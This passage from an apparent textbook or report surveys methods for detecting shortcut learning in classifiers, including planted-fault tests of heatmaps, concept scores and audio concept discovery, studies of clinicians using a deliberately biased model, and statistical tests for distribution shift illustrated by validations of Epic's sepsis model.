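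These successes don't show how often explanations work, because researchers publish the faults they find and may never learn of the ones they miss. DeGrave and colleagues also had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they made any maps, since their ill and healthy patients came from different sources. A tester who has just received a model from a supplier may not suspect any fault.

### Planting a fault

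In a planted-fault test, researchers put the shortcut into the model themselves, so they know what a good explanation should reveal. For an image classifier the test goes as follows:

1. Add a cue to the training pictures of one class, for instance by pasting a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of a young child, and train a model on them. Train a second model on the same pictures without the tag.
2. Confirm that the first model relies on the tag and the second doesn't.
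3. Explain the outputs of both models, using pictures with the tag and pictures without it.
4. Count how often the explanations reveal the tag in the faulty model (detections) and how often they appear to reveal it in the sound one (false alarms).

The second step matters because a model can ignore a cue in its training data, as RoBERTa apparently ignored some of the text cues that UNMASK tested. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check it with a *spurious score*:

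score = P( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for picture x, and j is the class that the cue accompanied in training. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to older age groups. If the model assigns 180 of them to young children once the tag is pasted on, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and cue.

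False alarms matter as much as detections when most models are sound. If 10 of the 100 models a company examines rely on a shortcut, a method that flags 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones will give 8 correct warnings and 27 false ones. Staff who have investigated a few false warnings may stop taking warnings seriously.

### Heatmaps of faulty and sound models

Adebayo and his colleagues ran the planted-fault test on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a slight blur in the background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes but are unlikely to notice the blur.

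The researchers compared four attribution methods by scoring how similar two maps look. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The ideal map for a faulty model marks only the cue. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The first figure in each cell is the range for plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image) and Integrated Gradients, and the second is for Guided Backpropagation.

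| Maps compared | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and the ideal map, cue present | The method can confirm a known cue | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps, cue absent | A tester gets no warning | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps, cue present | A sound model may look faulty | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

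All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture and the model relied on it. None of them marked the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. The best score for the blur on any of the three datasets was 0.35.

More troubling, the sound models' maps often marked the tag even though these models didn't rely on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A tester who saw a bright tag on such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used the tag.

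Guided Backpropagation scored highest at confirming the tag but also had the most trouble with false alarms. It was probably tracing outlines, as in the scrambling test, and a printed tag has sharp outlines.

The scores for pictures without the tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a tester who didn't know about the tag. But for three of the methods the similarity was weak, so the maps of the faulty and sound models did differ. Two sound models trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, but the measure doesn't include that comparison. The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because a tester normally has no sound model to compare with the one being tested, and a map of an untagged picture can't highlight a tag.

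That comparison also assumes the tester sees only pictures without the cue. This would be true of a hospital testing a purchased model on its own X-rays. A tester with the developer's held-out data would have plenty of tagged pictures, but would have to recognise the tag as a fault rather than as one of the method's false alarms.

### Named concepts and influential training examples

The second kind of explanation that Adebayo and colleagues tested measures how much a model depends on a concept that the tester names. In the method they used, TCAV, the tester supplies pictures that contain the concept, and the software finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other pictures. It then calculates whether a small push in that direction would raise the model's score for a given class.

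For the hand X-rays, the concepts were regions that a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the faulty and sound models. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can only test for concepts that the tester thinks to include.

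Software can propose concepts by cutting pictures into segments and grouping similar segments. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction, meaning how much the model's error on the test picture would change if a training picture counted for more in training. When a model relies on the tag, the most influential training pictures for a tagged X-ray tend to have tags too. Again, the tester has to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the training pictures have in common.

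A common quality check for these rankings would have misled anyone who relied on it, because the faulty models scored better than the sound one. The check measures how many of the most influential pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, on the theory that a good model learns about young hands from other young hands. The faulty models presumably scored better because the tag linked the pictures of its class.

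Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the results that a tester who wants to confirm a visible shortcut with a heatmap should use inputs that contain the suspected cue and explain the score of the class that the cue predicts. This advice is for checking a shortcut the tester already suspects, and they found nothing that reliably reveals an unsuspected one.

### A signal that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to these measures. The measures use different units for heatmaps, lists of concepts and sets of training examples, so the scores can't show which kind of explanation is best. The scores also lack a clear zero. In the paper's tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct answer, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity close to 0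 for random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the pictures and on how the software scales the maps.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier. It receives one explanation at a time and has to decide whether the model behind it was faulty or sound. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% means that it is guessing. In theory, the lowest average error such a classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

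loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of faulty models and those of sound ones. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers report accuracy because real classifiers seldom come close enough to this limit for the loss to give a good estimate of D.

For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The pictures showed simple computer-generated shapes, flat in one dataset and three-dimensional in the other. The planted cues were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise across the whole picture.

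| Pictures and planted cue | Heatmaps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every result is above 50%. For the 3D shapes, the classifier could identify a faulty model from heatmaps of pictures that didn't contain the cue or belong to the class the cue had accompanied. It was right for at least 98.4% of these heatmaps, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that would help a person. Learning a shortcut apparently changes how a network processes even unrelated pictures.

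The two papers measure different things, so they are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether an explanation looks different or points to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues ask whether it contains any information a program could learn to use. Their program learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound, and all the faulty ones had the same shortcut as the models in the test. A tester who doesn't know the shortcut can't build such a training set.

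A developer could plant common faults, such as tags and stripes, in copies of a model and train a detector for each fault. This might be worthwhile for a product line with many similar models, but it would require hundreds of extra networks. Cardozo and colleagues also don't show that a detector trained on one cue would recognise another, and it is unclear whether results from toy shapes would hold for X-rays.

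### Turning explanations into words

A newer approach looks for patterns across many explanations and describes them in ordinary language. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tried it on classifiers that recognise sounds.

Their system divides each clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, silences different combinations of pieces, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then keeps the most important 10% of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-capable language models each describe what remains. Another language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips from a class and lists up to five concepts that recur in that class but not in others. The system keeps a concept only if at least three of the six audio models support it, because any one of them may describe sounds that aren't there.

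The researchers planted the faults by training classifiers on real recordings in which the target sound occurred together with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on recordings without the second sound. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly better on test clips with the second sound than on clips without it. Each score below is the average of two shares, the target clips that the classifier recognised and the other clips that it correctly rejected, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

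| Target and planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

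The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The system clearly named three of them and described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It did not list a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on one, or any of the planted sounds for the classifiers trained without them.

This result is better than the heatmap studies would suggest, and nobody had to tell the system which sounds to look for. It probably helped that the clips contained the planted sounds, as held-out clips from the same source normally would. But the experiment covers only five pairs of sounds, with about 50 test clips per class. The researchers also knew the right answers when they read the lists, and someone who didn't know about the wind might have overlooked "continuous sound".

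Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms. That is true of the planted sounds, but the list for the applause classifier trained without laughter also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". They traced "explosion" to audio models that mislabelled applause. "Beep" probably came from music that the silencing had cut short, since 15 of the 30 clips contained music. The researchers count "beep" and "crowd noise" as a strength, because they may point to shortcuts that nobody planted. A tester would have to remove the music and see whether the classifier's answers changed before treating music as a shortcut, and each odd item on a list adds to that work.

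The choice of audio model also mattered. One of the six, Audio Flamingo Next, would have found all the expected concepts by itself, including the wind, while another found only two of the five expected for the classifiers trained with the planted sounds. Using several models is sensible because a tester cannot know beforehand which one will detect a particular fault.

### When few examples break the pattern

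Lists and groups of explanations work best when the data contain enough examples of each kind. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods of correcting image classifiers in a harder and more realistic situation, where data are scarce and almost every example fits the shortcut. Four of the methods need labels showing which pictures contain the misleading cue, so the researchers ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar attribution maps.

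They report that the grouping method struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance. This is a serious limitation, because a model is most likely to learn a shortcut when very few examples contradict it. Having so few of these examples also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If only five of 1,000 validation pictures break the pattern, each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the measured accuracy on those pictures.

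The corrections that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't need labels for the cue. It relies on a *counterfactual explanation*, a version of the input with a small, realistic change that makes the model give a different answer. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, a classifier of smiles has learned to rely on a watermark that is bolder in most of the smiling pictures. The method works like this:

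1. Software alters a picture of an unsmiling person until the classifier calls it smiling.
2. A teacher, either a human expert or a model known to be unbiased, looks at the altered picture. If the mouth has changed into a smile, the teacher agrees with the classifier.
3. If the mouth is the same and only the watermark has become bolder, the teacher labels the picture "not smiling" and adds it to the training data.
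4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

The share of altered pictures on which the teacher agrees with the classifier also helps find faults. If the teacher agrees on only 40 of 100, the classifier often changes its answer for reasons unrelated to smiling. The teacher only needs to recognise a smile and doesn't have to suspect the watermark in advance.

Bender helped to develop this method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The method also depends on software that can convincingly alter the relevant kind of picture, and on a teacher who can judge the changes. A radiologist may find it much harder to tell whether an altered X-ray now shows pneumonia than whether a face is smiling.

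### Whether people reject a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants saw a heatmap, concept scores, influential training examples or no explanation. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

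| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who did not know about the cues, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. This suggests some readers had doubts, but a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, would not stop a release. People shown training examples gave the sound model a 3 as well, so the examples made them cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

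People rejected the faulty model only when they had both concept scores and a warning about possible cues. A warning without an explanation didn't help, and people who had a warning and a heatmap still gave the faulty model a 3. Perhaps the concept scores worked better because they named the cue, while a heatmap leaves the reader to work out what the bright area contains.

About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, but only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. Professional testers might do better, but Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to spot mistakes in a model of house prices even when they could read its weights.

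### Clinicians and a biased model

The people who use a model every day are sometimes relied on to catch faults that earlier checks missed. The FDA has called for medical AI to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review its reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The randomised study in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

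Each clinician read short accounts of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure. They assessed two patients without help, to establish a baseline, and then six with predictions from an AI model. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six and had been deliberately biased for the other three. The researchers showed 226 of the clinicians heatmaps with all six predictions and gave the other 231 the predictions alone.

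The biases were crude. One version gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah, always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The predictions for the other two diagnoses stayed normal.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the model. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

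| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by several times as much as the standard model raised it. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

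The heatmaps showed the fault. When the model reacted to a patient's age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and doesn't help a doctor diagnose pneumonia. The clinicians could see this, but most had little reason to look for it. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 66.7% of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics.

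Other experiments have mostly tested explanations of models that work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The heatmap's added gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with Jabbour and colleagues' study, where heatmaps made only a small difference with the standard model, but the experiment didn't test whether heatmaps expose a fault.

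A trial can make explanations look safer than they are if it leaves out wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but the trial included only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that simply persuaded people to follow the model would have done well in that trial and badly in Jabbour and colleagues'.

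### Why readers miss faults, and what helps

One reason is that the fault may not appear in the cases people examine. Delzer and Bender point out that many explanations of a faulty model look sensible because the inputs don't contain the cue. If 5% of inputs contain it, someone who studies 20 randomly chosen heatmaps has a 36% chance of seeing no input with the cue (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 60 heatmaps, the chance falls to about 5%. Methods that group all the explanations or summarise them in words reduce this problem, as long as the data contain enough examples of the cue.

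People also have to interpret the explanations they see. Someone looking at a bright collarbone on a heatmap must realise that the model is reacting to bone density, that bone density reflects age, and that age is driving the diagnosis. Jabbour told her university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A concept score labelled "tag", or a picture in which only the watermark has changed, needs much less interpretation.

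A clearer display isn't necessarily better at exposing faults, though. The systematic review describes an experiment on 118 people without medical training, in which counterfactual pictures did significantly better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, satisfaction and trust. Greater trust is welcome if the model is sound, but it could make a faulty model harder to catch. Designers should therefore measure whether people reject bad predictions as well as whether they like the display.

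Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had little chance to notice a pattern, because they were busy diagnosing patients and each saw the biased model only three times. A tester with no diagnosis to make can spend a day on the model, compare patients who differ only in age, and look up what each highlighted area contains. It makes sense to have testers search for shortcuts and to tell clinicians about specific known weaknesses, such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80". The results for concept scores suggest that naming the cue may help, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a warning.

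An organisation that relies on its staff to catch faults can test those staff with false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for a system that recommends insulin doses. In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions that the explanation assigned to each feature, had experts check that the shuffled explanations weren't plausible by accident, and showed them to clinicians without warning. A hospital could include a few such cases in a training session, along with some predictions from a deliberately biased model, and count how many its staff question.

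## Testing whether a new setting differs from the one the model was built for

Testers who know that a pneumonia model relies partly on the type of scanner still need to know which scanners a hospital has, and which patients it scans on each, to judge whether the model is safe to use there. A written statement of intended use covers the differences between settings that people already know about. Statistical tests can find others in the data, but some appear only when testers compare the model's predictions with what happened to local patients.

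### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. If x stands for a case's inputs and y for its outcome, the probability of meeting a given combination can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes how common each set of inputs is, and p(y) describes how common each outcome is. The conditional term p(y | x) describes how likely an outcome is for someone with a given set of inputs, and p(x | y) describes how common each set of inputs is among people with a given outcome.

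| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Visible without local outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (*covariate shift*) | p(x), while p(y \| x) stays the same | The new hospital's patients are older, but patients of the same age and health have the same risk | Yes |
| Frequency of outcomes (*label shift*) | p(y), while p(x \| y) stays the same | Pneumonia is more common, but ill and healthy lungs look the same as before | Often, indirectly |
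| Relation between inputs and outcome (*concept shift*) | p(y \| x) | Patients with asthma get less care than before, so more of them die | Not if the inputs stay the same |

Testers can detect label shift indirectly because a higher rate of illness changes the mix of inputs. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia and 20% of people without it have a lung opacity. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, 26% of all patients will have an opacity, and if 30% have pneumonia, 38% will. A tester who has the X-rays but no diagnoses can see this rise and calculate the 30% rate by solving 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.38, where p is the share of patients with pneumonia. The change also matters for individual patients, because the chance that someone with an opacity has pneumonia rises from 31% to 63%.

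The calculation assumes that opacities are as common as before among ill people and among healthy people. If the new hospital treats more people with old lung scars, opacities could rise by the same amount without any extra pneumonia, and counting them would not distinguish the two cases. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton note in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that correcting for a shift is impossible without some assumption, so researchers often assume either covariate shift or label shift.

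In practice, a new setting tends to differ from the original in several of these ways at once. The hypothetical hospitals A and B, for example, differ in their mix of scanners, their overall rate of disease, and the rate of disease among patients with portable scans.

### Training a second model to tell old data from new

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Many traditional tests compare one measurement at a time, which is awkward for an X-ray with thousands of pixels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a version that uses a classifier:

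1. Take equal numbers of old and new records, and label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to predict whether a record is old or new.
4. Measure its accuracy on the second part.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high.

If the sources are the same, the classifier has nothing to learn and will be right about half the time. With 1,000 test records, an accuracy above roughly 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100 records, the cutoff is about 58.2%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference:

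power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here n is the number of test records, ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus one half, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. If the true accuracy is 55%, the test has a 94% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 test records and a 26% chance with 100.

Testers can also score the second model by AUC, which here measures how often it ranks a new record above an old one, so 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Suppose the model's only input is the scanner type. The old records come from hospital A, where half the scans are portable, and the new ones come from hospital B, where all of them are. In half of the old-new pairs, the old scan came from a fixed scanner and the model ranks the pair correctly. The other half are ties, which count as half right, so the AUC is 0.75.

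The second model can also show what has changed. Testers can look at the records it classifies as new with the most confidence, or use attribution methods to find the inputs it relies on. If it relies on scanner type, they can then check whether the pneumonia model does too.

This test needs a fair amount of data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that such tests are unsuitable for small datasets because they cannot use the full sample to calculate the result, and that they lose power because accuracy can only take certain values. A result near 0.5 from 50 patients is therefore weak evidence that two hospitals are alike.

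### Small samples and harmless differences

Rabanser and colleagues compared several detectors on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They altered the test images in various ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing some of one class. The best detector overall did not need a second classifier. It used the outputs of the original model, comparing the probabilities the model gave to each class on old and new images. For each class, the comparison measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

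Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of images to which the model gives a probability of z or less. Ten classes require ten comparisons, so the researchers used a stricter cutoff for each one to keep down the number of false alarms. The table shows how often each detector found the simulated shifts.

| Detector | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs, one class at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
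| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A second classifier, scored by accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The output test detected large shifts more than half the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect small shifts that often. Removing some images of one class, a form of label shift, was especially hard to detect. The test detected it in 7% of trials with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

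A hospital could run the output test on a purchased model without seeing its weights if the vendor supplies the model's outputs for the original patients. Those outputs are a list of scores, which is easier to share than medical records.

An alarm doesn't mean the model will fail. The tests raised one for the digit collection's standard split into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as random. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right, which did no noticeable harm to accuracy. In another collection, the old and new images showed the same objects from opposite sides. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier still performed well.

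Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by having someone label the examples that the second classifier most confidently classifies as new, then measuring the original model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of accuracy on the new data with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. With only 10 labels, each one accounts for 10 percentage points of the estimate, so a cautious tester would collect more.

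### Running the test on attributions

Testing the inputs can flag a change in something the model ignores, while testing the outputs can miss changes that cancel out. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose testing the attributions instead, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction. They calculate SHAP scores for held-out records from the old setting and for records from the new one, then train a second model to tell old from new using only these scores. An AUC near 0.5, about what guessing would achieve, suggests that the original model is using its inputs in the same way in both settings.

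Suppose a model predicts f = x₁ + x₂ and ignores a third input, x₃. In the old data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2, so their averages are 0.5 and 1.5. For a simple additive model with independent inputs, each input's Shapley attribution is its weight times its distance from its average. The attributions are therefore x₁ − 0.5 for x₁, x₂ − 1.5 for x₂, and always 0 for x₃. The table shows one record through two changes.

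| Record | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Prediction | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.1, +0.2, 0 |
| x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 | +0.9, −0.8, 0 |
| Only x₃ rises by 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.1, +0.2, 0 |

If the first change happens to every record, all the predictions stay the same, so a test on the outputs detects no change. The attributions for x₁ used to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and now lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the second model can separate the old attributions from the new ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1. If only x₃ changes, a test on the inputs detects a change, even though the attributions and predictions stay the same.

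Two records with different predictions must also have different attributions, because each record's attributions add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

The software has to use the same baseline for both sets of records. If it used the new averages, 1.5 and 0.5, for the new records, the attributions in the second row would return to −0.1 and +0.2, and the test would not detect the change. The version of SHAP that can give an unused input a nonzero attribution, because of its correlation with other inputs, might still cause an alarm when only that input changes.

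Mougan and colleagues also tested a change in how two inputs vary together. They drew 50,000 old and 50,000 new records. Each input had the same distribution in both sets, but the correlation between the inputs was 0 in the old records and 0.2 in the new ones. The outcome depended on the product of the inputs. Tests on each input separately found no significant difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the attributions found a highly significant one.

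A classifier that used both inputs together could also detect the change in correlation, but it raised a false alarm when an unused input shifted. Tests on the outputs handled both cases correctly but couldn't identify which inputs were responsible. Of the methods the researchers compared, only the attribution test handled both cases correctly and identified the inputs that had changed. It also responded more strongly than a test on the outputs as the correlation increased. However, the researchers designed these examples to illustrate the attribution test's advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how often it would outperform the other methods on real data.

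In a more realistic trial, they trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes. They then compared its attributions on that data with its attributions on 2018 data from California and elsewhere in the United States. The 2018 data from California was the most similar to the original data, and the data from Puerto Rico was the least similar. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico. A tester can use this to decide where to look first, but the AUC alone doesn't show whether the model's predictions were worse in Puerto Rico.

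Because the attribution test ignores inputs the model doesn't use, it can miss changes that matter. Suppose a hospital trained its model on data that included no pregnant patients. The model could not have learned anything from the entry for pregnancy, so that entry's attribution would be 0. If the next hospital treats many pregnant women, the attribution test could miss the change while the input test detects it. It is safer to run both tests and check any disagreement against the statement of intended use.

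The same method can compare groups of people within one setting. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses it to check whether a model treats social groups alike. If a second model can identify a person's group from the attributions, the original model is using people's information differently depending on their group.

### Changes that only local outcomes reveal

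These tests can all miss a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs themselves stay the same. Suppose a new hospital uses the pneumonia model, and its patients have the same ages, symptoms and medical histories as the original ones. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for each of 100 patients with asthma. That was correct at the original hospital, where such patients went straight to intensive care. The new hospital treats them on ordinary wards, and 15 die instead of 5. All the tests still give an AUC of about 0.5, because the inputs, predictions and attributions are the same as before.

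Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of shopping habits before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, when the same facts about a customer could predict different purchases. They say unlabelled data can predict a fall in accuracy with reasonable reliability only under specific assumptions, such as no concept shift.

The remedy is *local validation*, comparing the model's predictions with known outcomes in the new setting. This requires enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. If only 20 of the patients with asthma had known outcomes, three deaths would be three times the number the model predicted, but chance would produce at least three about 8% of the time even if the model were right.

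An explanation could give an earlier warning here. Doctors who had seen the model's asthma rule could ask whether the new hospital gives asthma patients the same care. They wouldn't need statistics, but they would need a readable model or a faithful explanation, and someone who knows both hospitals.

### Outside tests of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

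*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

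Part of the gap between this result and Epic's own came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The mismatch is in the quantity predicted, which is the first line of the statement of intended use, so comparing the two hospitals' inputs could not have revealed it.

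The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Like the use of a portable scanner, an order for antibiotics reflects what staff already suspect, so they may learn little from an alert based on it.

Later results for the first version were also poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

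Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. At every site, the new version had a higher AUC than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

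| Result for the second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no usable score was available | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Another hospital's results are not enough, because hospitals can need different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began before patients reached hospital, and worse at the two sites that were single specialist centres with more complex patients.

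The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so appear correct, a weakness that is hard to avoid once a model is in use. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

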